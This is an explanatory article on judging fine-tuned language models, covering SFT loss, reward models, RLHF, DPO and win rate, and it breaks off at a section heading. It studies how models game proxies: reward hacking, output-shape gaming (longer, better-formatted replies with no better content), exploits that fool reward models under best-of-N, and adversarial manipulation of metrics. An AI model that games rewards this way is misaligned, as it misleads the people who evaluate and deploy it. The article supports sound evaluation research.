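# Judging a fine-tuned model by proxy metrics and by its own behaviour

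## What is measured when a model is fine-tuned

A large language model assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or a piece of a word) given the text so far, and it writes by drawing one token after another from those probabilities. Developers first train the model on a very large body of general text. Fine-tuning is further training on a much smaller set of examples chosen for a purpose, such as answering a company's customers. Someone must then decide whether to put the fine-tuned model into use. In that decision, the fine-tuned model is the *candidate* and the model it would replace is the *incumbent*.

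During a training run, the software reports numbers every few steps. Most of them are *proxy metrics*, which are easy to compute and stand in for the outcome that matters, usually a person getting some piece of work done. A falling loss or a rising accuracy is a *learnability signal*, which shows that the model can fit the training signal. This is useful because a run that cannot fit its data has little to offer, and these metrics let developers spot such a run early and with little effort. They don't show whether the fine-tuned model is better than the one it would replace.

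In a hypothetical example, an online shop wants to improve its support assistant. It has 5,000 past conversations between customers and its human agents, trains on 4,500 of them and holds back the other 500.

### Supervised fine-tuning

Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) trains a model to reproduce reference answers. For the shop, the reference answer to a customer's message is whatever the human agent wrote back. Training raises the probability that the model gives to each token of that reply. The *validation loss* is the average negative log-probability over replies that the shop kept out of training:

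$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{val}} = -\frac{1}{M}\sum_{(x,y)}\sum_{t}\log p_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$$

Here $x$ is the customer's message, $y_t$ is the token at position $t$ of the agent's reply, $y_{<t}$ is the part of the reply before that position, and $M$ is the number of reply tokens in the held-back set. A lower loss is better, and a loss of 0.69 corresponds to a typical probability of one half per token.

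*SFT Trainer*, a page in Hugging Face's documentation for the open-source training library TRL, lists two metrics besides the loss. Entropy measures how widely the model spreads its predictions over possible next tokens. Mean token accuracy is the share of positions at which the model's top prediction matches the reference token.

Suppose the shop's validation loss falls from 1.9 to 1.4. The typical probability per token rises from about 15% to about 25%, so the candidate has become clearly better at predicting what the agents wrote. The loss is an average that weights every token equally, so a token in the greeting counts as much as one in the refund deadline. It does not measure whether the agents were right about the deadline or what the candidate would write on its own.

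### Reward models and reinforcement learning

Good reference answers are expensive to write, and people often find it easier to say which of two answers is better. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) uses such comparisons. Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, used it to turn OpenAI's GPT-3 into InstructGPT. After a round of supervised fine-tuning, they asked paid labelers to rank four to nine answers to the same prompt, so each ranking yielded 6 to 36 pairs. They then trained a *reward model* on those pairs, a network that takes a prompt $x$ and an answer $y$ and returns a single score $r(x,y)$.

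The Bradley-Terry formula links scores to choices. It gives the probability that a person prefers answer $y_1$ to answer $y_2$:

$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \frac{e^{r(x,y_1)}}{e^{r(x,y_1)}+e^{r(x,y_2)}} = \sigma\big(r(x,y_1)-r(x,y_2)\big), \qquad \sigma(z)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

The probability that a labeler prefers one response to another depends only on the difference between their scores. Equal scores give 50%, a lead of one point gives 73% and a lead of two points gives 88%. Adding ten points to every score changes none of these probabilities, so the absolute level of a reward is meaningless by itself. Ouyang and colleagues set the zero point themselves by shifting the scores so that the labelers' own demonstrations averaged zero. Training the reward model means adjusting it until the formula gives high probability to the choices the labelers made.

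The main metric at this stage is *reward-model accuracy*, the share of held-out pairs in which the reward model scores the preferred answer higher. It should be compared with chance and with how often people agree with one another. Random guessing scores 50% on a benchmark of plain pairs, but 25% on most items in *REWARDBENCH 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025), which offer one correct answer and three wrong ones. The reward models of Ouyang and colleagues predicted 72.4% of the choices made by labelers whose judgments they were trained on, and 69.6% of those made by labelers they had never seen. Labelers agreed with one another on 72.6% of comparisons, so a score near 70% is better than it looks on its own.

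Reinforcement learning then uses the reward model as a judge. The language model under training, which the literature calls the *policy*, writes an answer to a prompt; the reward model scores it; and an algorithm, often proximal policy optimization (PPO), shifts probability towards answers that score well. The quantity to maximize is

$$\mathbb{E}\big[r(x,y)\big] - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi_\theta \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}\big)$$

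where $\pi_\theta$ is the policy, $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is a frozen reference model (normally the one that came out of supervised fine-tuning), and the KL divergence measures how far the policy's outputs have moved from the reference. The coefficient $\beta$ sets the price of moving. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, give the reasons for charging it: the reward model is accurate only near the kind of text it learned from, and without a penalty the policy may shrink to a handful of high-scoring answers.

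A reinforcement-learning log records more than a supervised one. Hugging Face's *PPO Trainer* lists the mean reward-model score, the KL divergence, the entropy and the number of end-of-sequence tokens, which indicates how many answers ended properly. The trainer also prints sample answers from different points in the run. For a related trainer, Hugging Face's *TRL documentation* adds the mean, shortest and longest answer length. If the shop trained this way and saw the mean reward climb, it would know that the reward model scores the candidate's replies higher than before. Whether customers would also score them higher depends on the reward model, and the log contains no check on that.

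### Direct preference optimization

Rafailov and colleagues found a way to learn from preference pairs without a separate reward model or any reinforcement learning. Their starting point is the objective above, whose best possible policy has a known form: the reference model's probability for each answer, multiplied by $e^{r(x,y)/\beta}$ and divided by a constant $Z(x)$ that makes the probabilities sum to one. Solving that equation for the reward gives

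$$r(x,y) = \beta\log\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)} + \beta\log Z(x)$$

Nobody can afford to compute $Z(x)$, which is a sum over all possible answers. But it depends only on the prompt, and the Bradley-Terry formula uses only the difference between two rewards for the same prompt, so the term cancels. What remains is a loss that depends on nothing except the policy, the reference model and the data. To write it briefly, let $u(y) = \beta\log\pi_\theta(y\mid x) - \beta\log\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)$ for any answer $y$. With $y_w$ for the preferred answer and $y_l$ for the rejected one, the DPO loss is

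$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} = -\mathbb{E}\big[\log\sigma\big(u(y_w)-u(y_l)\big)\big]$$

The quantity $u(y)$ is the *implicit reward* of an answer. It measures, on a logarithmic scale, how much more likely the answer is under the policy than under the reference model. When training starts from the reference model, every implicit reward is initially zero and the loss is $\log 2$, about 0.693. A sample log in Thinking Machines' *dpo guide* shows a loss of 0.684 when the run is 8% complete, so training has had little effect yet.

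The DPO loss falls as the gap between the probabilities of the preferred and rejected answers widens, which can happen because the preferred answer becomes more probable or the rejected one less so. Hugging Face's *DPO Trainer* notes that in practice training usually widens the gap by lowering the probability of the rejected answer rather than raising that of the preferred one. The same page lists the log-probabilities of both answers separately, so a developer can see which has changed. Suppose the shop's staff had marked the better of two draft replies for a few thousand messages. A falling DPO loss would show that the candidate favoured the chosen drafts over the rejected ones more strongly than the model it started from, but not that the chosen drafts had become any more probable.

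### Three quantities called accuracy

In logs and papers on preference training, "accuracy" may refer to any of three numbers. Each is a share of preference pairs, but each uses a different scorer.

| Quantity | What supplies the scores | A pair counts as correct when |
|---|---|---|
| Reward-model accuracy | A separate reward model | $r(x,y_w) > r(x,y_l)$ |
| Implicit reward accuracy | The candidate, relative to its reference model | $\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_w\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_w\mid x)} > \log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_l\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_l\mid x)}$ |
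| Ranking accuracy | The candidate alone | $\pi_\theta(y_w\mid x) \ge \pi_\theta(y_l\mid x)$ |

Reward-model accuracy measures the judge, not the candidate. If the shop's reward model reached 90%, it would usually agree with the staff on that sort of pair, but the shop would still know nothing about the assistant. Implicit reward accuracy measures only how the candidate has changed from the reference model. A pair can count as correct even when the candidate still gives the rejected reply the higher probability, because the reference model favoured that reply even more strongly. This figure appears in DPO logs, and the guide from Thinking Machines labels it simply "accuracy".

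Ranking accuracy leaves the reference model out of the comparison. In *Preference Learning Algorithms Do Not Learn Preference Rankings*, Chen, Malladi and colleagues (2024) consider it the more practical of the two measures for DPO models, because users receive text from the policy itself and not from a ratio of two models. They don't go so far as to recommend it as a measure of quality. One problem is that each additional token multiplies a reply's probability by a number below one, so long replies look improbable, and the preferred reply is usually the longer one. On one validation set, Zephyr-7B-DPO had a ranking accuracy of 42% with raw probabilities and 54% with length-corrected ones. The corrected figure is also flawed, because it is unclear how anyone would generate text from length-corrected probabilities.

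### Fixed text and generated text

Validation loss and all three accuracies are computed by having the model score text that already exists. To compute the loss at token 50 of an agent's reply, the software feeds the model the 49 tokens that the agent wrote before it. A badly wrong prediction at token 10 doesn't affect later predictions, because the model is given the agent's actual token 10 before it predicts token 11.

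When the candidate replies to a customer, it builds on the tokens it has already written rather than on an agent's reply. If it gets the order number wrong in the first line, the wrong number stays in the text and affects every later sentence. The candidate's reply can also loop or run on without end. Scoring a fixed reply can't reveal this problem, because that reply ends where the agent stopped writing.

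Zhang and Ranganath (2025), in *Preference learning made easy*, state the problem in general terms. Reward accuracy and ranking accuracy usually rest on stored pairs of answers, and the model under test may hardly ever produce either answer. They ask what a sound evaluation would need if preference data were all one had. It should follow the judges' preferences when both sides give a fixed answer, and it should weight each answer by how often the model actually produces it. They prove that only the *win rate*, or a version of it that passes the preference probabilities through some increasing function, meets both demands. For a candidate $\pi$ and an opponent $\pi_0$,

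$$\text{win rate} = \mathbb{E}_{x}\;\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi(\cdot\mid x)}\;\mathbb{E}_{y_0\sim\pi_0(\cdot\mid x)}\big[P(y \succ y_0\mid x)\big]$$

In practice, both models answer each prompt, a judge compares the two answers, and the score is the share of prompts on which the judge prefers the candidate's answer.

A win rate is hard to interpret without knowing the opponent and the judge. Ouyang and colleagues found that the largest InstructGPT model won 85% of comparisons against GPT-3, but only 71% when GPT-3's prompt included a few worked examples. Chen and colleagues call human win rate the gold standard but point out that it is costly and varies with the pool of raters, while language models that act as judges are cheaper but have their own biases and sometimes miss plain violations of the instructions. *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019) raised an earlier concern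 about its own results. When the people who supplied the training comparisons also grade the finished model, good grades show that training fitted their judgements, but not that those judgements capture what anyone cares about.

The mean reward in a reinforcement-learning log falls between a proxy metric and a measurement of the model's own behaviour. Unlike the other proxies, it is based on text that the policy has written, but the policy is trained to maximise the scores that the reward model gives this text.

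A *native behaviour check* tests what the candidate generates in the format and setting in which people will use it. The more usual term in papers is "downstream evaluation", which is looser and can include benchmarks where the model only scores ready-made options. For the shop, a native check would mean running the candidate and the incumbent on the 500 held-back messages with the live system's instructions, its order-lookup tool and its length limit. If the candidate won 60% of those comparisons, the shop would know that its judges preferred the new replies, but not why.

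### Four questions for a candidate

The most basic check is whether the candidate has collapsed. *Collapse* includes degenerate output, such as repetition, endless answers and empty answers, and a severe loss of variety. For example, the shop's assistant might send everyone the same three-sentence apology, whatever they had asked. A judge who sees one reply at a time could find each copy acceptable, so the check has to compare many replies as well as examine each one.

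A fine-tuned model that writes normally and wins comparisons may be winning through *output-shape gaming*, which means raising a score through length, formatting, tone or template without better content. For example, its replies may be twice as long as before, with a bulleted list and a warm closing line, but carry the same information. Win rate alone does not distinguish this from an improvement.

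An average over new conversations can also hide a loss on particular tasks. A *protected task* is one on which the incumbent already performs well and the candidate must not get worse. Perhaps the old assistant reliably declined to give out another customer's address. If that request came up in only a dozen of the 5,000 conversations, one or two of them will probably be in the held-back set, and the average over 500 messages will barely change if the candidate handles them badly. The shop has to write tests specifically for such tasks and run both models on them.

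The shop set out to improve *task success*, which means whether the candidate completes the user's task. This is judged by the result, not by how the answer looks. For a refund, the evidence is an entry for the right amount in the payment system, however well the reply is written. Past conversations are of limited help because each customer's second message responds to what a human agent said, and the candidate may have said something else. To measure task success over a whole conversation, the shop needs a test copy of its order system and a person or program to play the customer.

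## Theory: how a proxy can improve while behaviour worsens

Many different models can have the same DPO loss or mean reward, because each number depends on only a small part of what a model does. A training run can therefore improve either number while making the model worse.

### Both replies become less likely

Suppose the shop's staff compared two draft replies to one customer, and the reference model gave each draft a log-probability of −40. The shop trains with DPO and sets $\beta$ to 0.1. After training, the preferred draft has a log-probability of −60 and the rejected one −100. The implicit rewards are

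$$u(y_w)=0.1\,(-60+40)=-2,\qquad u(y_l)=0.1\,(-100+40)=-6$$

The gap between them is 4, so the loss has fallen from 0.693 to $-\log\sigma(4)$, about 0.018, and the pair counts as correct. But the preferred draft is about 500 million times less likely than before (a factor of $e^{20}$).

That factor sounds worse than it is, since any one reply of normal length is very improbable. If the draft has 40 tokens, its typical probability per token fell from 37% to 22%, which is still a real deterioration. A validation loss computed on the draft would rise from 1.0 to 1.5. A healthier run might have raised the preferred draft's log-probability to −20 and lowered the rejected one's to −60, with the same gap of 4 and the same DPO loss of 0.018.

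Training can lower the very reply it should favour because both replies depend on the same weights. Write $g_w$ and $g_l$ for the gradients of the two log-probabilities. A small DPO step on this pair moves the weights along $g_w-g_l$, and for some positive constant $c$ the log-probabilities change by roughly

$$\Delta\log\pi(y_w)\approx c\,\big(\|g_w\|^2-g_w\!\cdot g_l\big),\qquad \Delta\log\pi(y_l)\approx c\,\big(g_w\!\cdot g_l-\|g_l\|^2\big)$$

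The difference between the two changes is $c\,\|g_w-g_l\|^2$, which is never negative, so the gap does not shrink. But the preferred reply loses probability whenever $g_w\!\cdot g_l$ is larger than $\|g_w\|^2$. This requires the two gradients to point in similar directions and the rejected reply's gradient to be longer. Pairs of replies that share most of their wording are likely candidates. Researchers call this drop in probability *likelihood displacement*, and it occurs in trained models.

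The probabilities of all possible replies sum to one, so the probability the two drafts lost has gone to other replies. Those replies may be better than either draft or much worse, and the DPO loss contains no term for them.

### Two accuracies disagree

Suppose the reference model ranks a pair the wrong way round, giving the preferred draft a log-probability of −60 and the rejected one −40. After training, these values are −55 and −45. Implicit reward accuracy counts the pair as correct because the preferred draft's log-probability has risen and the rejected one's has fallen. The pair is still wrong by ranking accuracy, since the trained model makes the rejected draft about 22,000 times more likely than the preferred one.

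The starting deficit here is 20, and training has recovered 10 of it. The pair counts as correct under implicit reward accuracy after any recovery above zero, but under ranking accuracy only once the recovery exceeds 20. With $\beta$ at 0.1, the model ranks the preferred draft higher only when the DPO loss on this pair is below 0.127. For a pair with a deficit of 5, the threshold is 0.474. The loss on a pair is therefore weak evidence of which draft the model ranks higher unless the reference model's deficit is also known.

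The opposite disagreement can also occur. If the reference model gives −40 to the preferred draft and −60 to the rejected one, and the tuned model gives −45 and −55, the tuned model still scores the preferred draft higher. But the pair counts as wrong under implicit reward accuracy, and the loss has risen to 1.31.

In the extreme case, every pair in the shop's validation set starts with a deficit of 20 and training halves it. The logged accuracy is then 100%, but the candidate still gives the rejected draft the higher probability in every pair.

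### Rare errors under heavy selection

A separate reward model can be accurate on almost all outputs and badly wrong on a few. Best-of-N sampling is the simplest setting in which to see the consequences. The language model writes $N$ answers to a prompt, and the system returns the one with the highest reward-model score. The language model is not trained further, so *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) describes the reward model as a reranker. The same review warns that a larger $N$ may make it easier to find outputs that exploit the reward model's errors.

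Suppose 1% of the assistant's replies are exploits, worthless text that the reward model ranks above every other reply, and suppose the reward model makes no other mistakes. It misranks a random pair of replies only when exactly one of them is an exploit, so its accuracy is about 98%. But the system returns an exploit whenever at least one appears among the $N$ samples, which has probability $1-0.99^N$, or 63% for $N=100$.

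If the true values of ordinary replies are spread evenly between 0 and 1 and an exploit is worth 0, the average true value of the returned reply is $0.99^N\cdot\frac{N}{N+1}$.

| Samples per prompt ($N$) | Chance of returning an exploit | Average true value |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 0.50 |
| 10 | 10% | 0.82 |
| 30 | 26% | 0.72 |
| 100 | 63% | 0.36 |
| 500 | 99% | 0.01 |

The reward model's average score for the returned reply rises at every step, but true value rises only until $N$ is about 10 and then falls sharply. At $N=100$, a perfect reward model would have reached 0.99. The *regret*, or shortfall from the best achievable value, is 0.63, so a reward model with low average error (this one is 98% accurate) can still lead to high regret.

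Khalaf, Mayrink Verdun and colleagues (2025), in *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models*, prove that if true value is bounded and non-negative, its average under best-of-N either rises throughout, falls throughout, rises and then falls, or falls and then rises as $N$ grows. The proof assumes that no two responses have the same score and rescales the scores to be uniform between 0 and 1, which changes little because best-of-N uses only their order. The theorem allows steady improvement, so the abstract goes too far in calling the rise and fall "inevitable". For example, without the exploits, the shop's curve would be $\frac{N}{N+1}$, which always rises.

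Khalaf and colleagues explain the decline by the winner's curse. The highest bidder in an auction has usually overestimated what the item is worth, and similarly, the highest-scoring reply out of many is likely to be one that the reward model overrates. Khalaf and colleagues also offer an algorithm for stopping at the peak, which needs true scores as well as proxy scores for a sample of outputs. Any method would probably need true scores, because the reward model's scores alone can't show whether the top 1% of replies are actually the best.

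Low average error protects the shop when selection is mild. Best-of-N can make a reply at most $N$ times as likely as it was, so errors that affect 1% of replies reach at most 10% of the output when $N$ is 10. It also matters which text the error is low on. *From Curiosity to Caution* (2026) describes an earlier method that is provably optimal if the reward model's expected squared error is small on the base model's own responses.

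Reinforcement learning can amplify rare replies far more than best-of-N. The ideal policy for the RLHF objective multiplies each reply's probability by $e^{r(x,y)/\beta}$ and rescales. If $\beta$ is 0.1, and exploits score 1 while everything else scores close to 0, the multiplier for an exploit is about 22,000. Exploits that made up one reply in 10,000 under the reference model then make up about 69% under the ideal policy, although the reward model ranks 99.98% of random pairs correctly. A real run may stop long before it reaches that policy, but the KL penalty in the objective doesn't rule out this outcome.

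Such errors can come from ordinary sampling noise. *Sail into the Headwind* (2024) considers preference data that include many comparisons involving a good response but very few involving a bad one. If people would reject the bad response 90% of the time but it appears in only one comparison, there is a 10% chance that the data record it as the winner. The paper proves that DPO and related methods can fail in this way even though they discourage large moves away from the initial model, because this does not make them cautious enough about responses with almost no evidence.

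### Goodhart effects

These failures are examples of Goodhart's law. In 1975, the economist Charles Goodhart observed that a statistical regularity tends to collapse once people try to use it for control. *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) distinguishes four ways this happens. The distinction matters when reading a training log because not all four make the candidate worse.

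*Regressional* Goodhart is the mildest effect, and it is unavoidable. The proxy $M$ equals the goal $G$ plus random noise, so selecting for high $M$ also selects for high noise. If the goal and the noise are independent and normally distributed with equal variance, then on average half of any lead in $M$ is a lead in $G$. The candidate with the highest score is still the best choice, but it will probably be worse than its score suggests.

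The distribution of the noise can change that conclusion. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (2024) studies the same equation, $M=G+\xi$, with different distributions for the error $\xi$. Normally distributed errors produce only a very weak effect. When the errors follow a power law with a thicker tail than the goal's, so that enormous errors are more common than enormous values of the goal, proxy and goal become negatively correlated among the top values of $M$. The result depends on the size of the largest errors, which an accuracy figure does not measure.

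The exploits in the shop's example are a case of *extremal* Goodhart, in which optimization moves the system into a region where the old relation between proxy and goal no longer holds. Manheim and Garrabrant write that this can happen because the proxy is a simplification that was adequate only over the range where it was fitted, or because the relation itself changes beyond some point. *Embedded Agency* (2019) notes that typical outputs avoid the problem, and that optimizing too hard leads away from them. It adds that the change can be sharp as a system scales up, which makes extremal failures harder to anticipate than regressional ones. If the shop tests its reward model only on agents' replies, the test will not cover the region where the exploits occur.

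*Causal* Goodhart arises when someone optimizes a feature that accompanies quality but doesn't produce it. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) gives answer length as an example. Informative answers may be both long and good, so a reward model may learn to reward length. Selecting answers by that score then yields longer answers that are no better. This is output-shape gaming, and it can happen in ordinary text without a rare exploit.

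In *adversarial* Goodhart, another agent with its own goals manipulates the metric. Manheim and Garrabrant illustrate this with the story of officials in colonial India who paid for dead cobras, which led people to breed cobras. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) set this case aside because the models in its experiments were too weak to manipulate a proxy deliberately. It warned that the regularities it measured might not hold once models could do so.

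### An accurate reward model that teaches slowly

Best-of-N depends only on the order of the scores, so a perfectly accurate reward model is always optimal for it. Reinforcement learning also depends on how far apart the scores are. Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025) derive the consequences of this difference in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?*

Their subject is policy gradient, the family of algorithms to which PPO belongs. These algorithms raise the probability of responses that score above the policy's current average and lower that of the rest. In the simplest policy, each response $y$ has one adjustable number $\theta_y$ that sets its probability. The gradient of the expected reward is then

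$$\frac{\partial\,\mathbb{E}[r]}{\partial\theta_y}=\pi(y)\,\big(r(y)-\bar r\big)$$

where $\bar r$ is the average reward under the policy. If every likely response scores close to the average, the gradient is close to zero and training barely moves. The quantity that captures this is the *reward variance*,

$$\mathrm{Var}_{y\sim\pi}\big[r(x,y)\big]=\tfrac12\,\mathbb{E}_{y,y'\sim\pi}\big[(r(x,y)-r(x,y'))^2\big]$$

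Suppose the assistant writes three replies equally often. One reward model scores them 0.9, 0.5 and 0.1, and another scores them 0.501, 0.500 and 0.499. Both rank the replies perfectly, but the first model's scores have 160,000 times the variance of the second's.

Razin and colleagues show that the time needed to raise the expected reward by a fixed amount is at least of the order of $\mathrm{Var}^{-1/3}$, where $\mathrm{Var}$ is the variance of the proxy reward under the initial policy, averaged over the training prompts. For the two reward models above, with everything else equal, the minimum time differs by a factor of about 54. The bound applies to increases in the true reward as well as the proxy. Earlier work had shown that low variance makes the gradient small. The new proof shows that the higher derivatives are small too, so the gradient cannot grow quickly during training.

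A reward model's accuracy therefore does not determine how fast the policy improves on the true reward. For any starting policy, there is a perfectly accurate reward model that makes this progress arbitrarily slow, because it ranks responses correctly but gives nearly equal scores to everything the policy is likely to write. There is also an almost completely inaccurate reward model that makes progress fast by giving a high score to a single good response, even though it gets nearly all the rest wrong. Its speed still depends on how often the policy produces that good response at the start.

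The best reward model also depends on the policy. Suppose responses A and B are both excellent, but one reward model rewards only A and another rewards only B. A policy that sometimes writes A but almost never writes B will learn quickly from the first reward model and hardly at all from the second. The reverse is true for a policy that sometimes writes B but almost never writes A. A ranking of reward models that ignores the policy therefore cannot show which one will train it best.

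The proofs assume exact gradients and infinitely small steps, whereas real training estimates gradients from samples. The minimum-time bound covers general language models that write token by token, but the results on speed and on the choice of policy assume a separate parameter for each possible response. The proofs also show only that some accurate reward models are poor teachers. Razin and colleagues say that accuracy itself is not the problem, since at almost any level of accuracy some reward models work well and others badly. They still consider accuracy desirable because accurate reward models are usually less susceptible to reward hacking, in which the true reward eventually falls while the proxy rises.

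They tested the theory on Pythia-2.8B, a small open language model. ArmoRM, a strong existing reward model, served as the ground truth and relabelled the preference data. They trained five reward models on different mixtures of pairs the policy had written and pairs from the UltraFeedback dataset. They made a sixth by compressing the ground truth's scores without changing their order. To make the comparison fair, they put all the scores on a common scale.

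| Reward model | Reward variance | Accuracy on the policy's own outputs | Accuracy on stored outputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Own-output pairs only | 0.630 | 66.0% | 63.0% |
| Half and half | 0.555 | 64.0% | 75.8% |
| Stored pairs only | 0.314 | 58.7% | 76.2% |
| Ground truth, squeezed | 0.111 | 100% | 100% |
| Ground truth | 0.256 | 100% | 100% |

The squeezed reward model raised the true reward much more slowly than less accurate ones did. In the first couple of epochs (passes through the training prompts), training on an imperfect proxy raised the true reward more than training on the true reward did. With longer training, however, the true reward levelled off sooner under a proxy and could decline. After one epoch, the gain in true reward had a correlation of 0.83 with reward variance, −0.28 with accuracy on the policy's own outputs, and −0.51 with accuracy on stored outputs. An average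 of variance and accuracy had the highest correlation, at 0.94.

The negative signs deserve little weight because the correlations come from only a few reward models, one of which was designed to have perfect accuracy and low variance. Razin and colleagues also note that the relation can differ for other sets of reward models. The reward model trained only on stored pairs is more informative. Of the five trained reward models, it was the most accurate on stored text and the least accurate on text the policy wrote. Reward models with this profile were poor at training policies and tended to cause reward hacking.

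A further experiment used four public reward models, which scored from 65.4 to 90.9 on RewardBench, and several starting policies from the Pythia and Llama 3.2 families. Which reward model gave the highest true reward depended on the starting policy. RM-Gemma-2B, the lowest scorer on the benchmark, had the highest reward variance for every policy and produced the largest rise in mean proxy reward, but true reward did not rise accordingly because the model was inaccurate. A steep reward curve therefore shows that the reward model gives the policy's outputs clearly different scores, but not that it ranks them correctly.

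All of these experiments used a reward model, not people, as the ground truth, and policies of at most 3 billion parameters. Low variance also has no simple fix. Multiplying every score by ten multiplies the variance by a hundred, but it also amplifies the noise in the gradient estimates, and it didn't change the trends in preliminary experiments.

### A lower DPO loss with a lower win rate

Slow learning leaves the candidate roughly where it started, but Zhang and Ranganath show that a model's answers can also get worse while its DPO loss improves. They check training objectives for *win rate-correspondence*, which means that whenever the objective improves, so does the win rate. Maximizing the average reward has this property, for a suitably transformed win rate, if the reward is correct and people's choices follow the Bradley-Terry formula. DPO lacks it for two reasons.

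One reason is that DPO learns from stored pairs, which may not include the responses that the trained model writes. Suppose people slightly prefer response A to response B and strongly prefer both to C. The reference model writes A 60% of the time, B 40% of the time and C practically never, so a dataset drawn from it contains only A and B. After training, the candidate writes A 9% of the time, B 1% and C 90%. If every label favours A and $\beta$ is 1, the DPO loss has fallen from 0.693 to 0.154. Implicit reward accuracy and ranking accuracy are both 100%, even though the candidate usually writes the response that people like least.

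Fresh samples from the candidate would expose C, but they don't restore the correspondence. The DPO loss depends on preference probabilities that its formula calculates from the policy, and these match people's real preferences only if the policy has already reached its ideal form. Until then, a policy with a lower loss can have a lower win rate. Zhang and Ranganath construct a case in which people choose A over B 90% of the time and B over C 60% of the time. The original model writes A, B and C with probabilities 0.1, 0.5 and 0.4.

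| | Probabilities of A, B, C | DPO loss | Win rate over the original | KL divergence from the original |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Candidate 1 | 0.60, 0.07, 0.33 | 0.59 | 69% | 0.87 |
| Candidate 2 | 0.56, 0.43, 0.01 | 0.64 | 70% | 0.86 |

Candidate 1 writes the best response slightly more often than the other candidate, but it writes the worst response a third of the time. It has the better loss despite its lower win rate. It is also further from the original model, so the KL penalty can't justify ranking it higher. The win rates differ by only one percentage point, and the example shows only that loss can improve while win rate falls, not how large the effect is.

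Supervised fine-tuning on preferred answers also has a limit that lower validation loss cannot remove. Suppose a model writes good replies half the time and bad ones half the time, and people always prefer a good reply to a bad one. Among preferred replies in random pairs, three quarters are good, so a model that fits these data perfectly writes a good reply 75% of the time. By Zhang and Ranganath's formula, its win rate over the original model is 62.5%. A model that always wrote a good reply would have a win rate of 75%.

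In theory, RLHF should beat DPO, and DPO should beat supervised fine-tuning. Zhang and Ranganath's experiments with Pythia-2.8B did not confirm this ranking. RLHF fell well short of its predicted win rate, and it performed even worse when the judge that scored the results replaced the learned reward model. They attribute the shortfall to the difficulty of optimization. Across 72 variants of win-rate optimization, a better training loss was a more reliable sign of a better win rate on test prompts than any choice of objective was. Training loss can therefore indicate behaviour when the objective is itself a form of win rate. For DPO, they recommend choosing checkpoints by win rate instead of loss.

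### What the proofs leave open

A proxy is unhackable if it can never improve while the true reward falls. *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) cites earlier results that unhackable proxies are very rare in complex environments and that, under mild conditions, we should expect reward hacking by default. Very few proxies could meet such a strict standard, and we can't infer from a proxy's failure to meet it how often, or how soon, a particular training run will go wrong.

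How common these failures are depends on quantities that no theorem supplies. If exploits make up 1% of the shop's replies, best-of-100 returns an exploit for most prompts. If they make up one in a million, it returns one for about 1 in 10,000 prompts, and the shop may never notice. Whether the gradient condition for likelihood displacement holds depends on how similar the drafts are, and the harm depends on which replies gain the lost probability. Finding out how often the failures occur requires training models and examining what they write.

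## Controlled training experiments: what happened to outputs when the proxy rose

To test whether these failures happen in practice, researchers train several models from the same starting point, varying one part of the training, and compare what the models write. The best-known experiments date from 2022 to 2024 and used models that are now old and mostly small. Several groups studied the same questions again in 2025 and 2026 with newer models.

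### Ranking accuracy and win rate

Chen and colleagues began with chat models that other groups had already released, including Llama 2 7B Chat, Gemma 7B IT and Zephyr 7B DPO. Most of them ranked fewer than 60% of pairs correctly on common preference datasets. To see how much better they could have done, Chen and colleagues worked out the result of perfect training. If a share $\alpha$ of raters prefers answer $y_w$ to answer $y_l$, the ideal policy $\pi^*$ satisfies

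$$\frac{\pi^*(y_w\mid x)}{\pi^*(y_l\mid x)}=\frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_w\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_l\mid x)}\left(\frac{\alpha}{1-\alpha}\right)^{1/\beta}$$

Suppose 80% of the shop's staff prefer one draft and $\beta$ is 0.1. Perfect training would multiply that draft's odds relative to the other by $4^{10}$, or about a million. That would correct most of the reference model's mistakes, but not a log-probability deficit of 20, as in the earlier example. On one validation set, the ideal ranking accuracy calculated from the formula for four released models was 93% to 99%, taking the median over a range of $\beta$ values. Their actual accuracy, using raw probabilities, was 40% to 42%.

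To find the cause of the gap, Chen and colleagues trained GPT-2, Pythia-2.8B and Llama 2 7B with DPO on an Anthropic dataset of human preferences, repeating each run with three random seeds. In the Pythia run they describe in detail, the loss fell steadily, but when validation loss was lowest, training had corrected fewer than 10% of the pairs that the reference model ranked wrongly. Most of the fall in loss came from widening the margin on pairs that were already in the right order. A developer who follows the common practice of keeping the checkpoint with the lowest validation loss would therefore get a model that ranks these pairs much as the reference model did.

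The next experiment compared ranking accuracy with the quality of generated answers. Chen and colleagues took checkpoints of Pythia-2.8B from a single epoch of DPO, had each generate 500 responses to prompts from the training data, and used a GPT-4 judge to calculate win rates. Ranking accuracy and win rate both rose early in training. As the weights moved further from their starting values, ranking accuracy kept rising but win rate fell. The loss on test data was still falling at this stage, so the usual sign of overfitting was absent.

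Chen and colleagues also trained nine versions of the model, multiplying the reference model's term in the DPO loss by factors from 0 to 2. Ranking accuracy and win rate moved together more closely when the reference model had more influence. They suspect that widening the gap too far damages the general writing ability the model acquired before fine-tuning, but they did not test this explanation directly.

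The win-rate result comes from one model of 2.8 billion parameters, one dataset and one automated judge. It gives no usable threshold, because a distance between two sets of Pythia weights has no obvious equivalent in another model. To find its own turning point, the shop would have to measure win rate at several checkpoints.

### Where the lost probability goes

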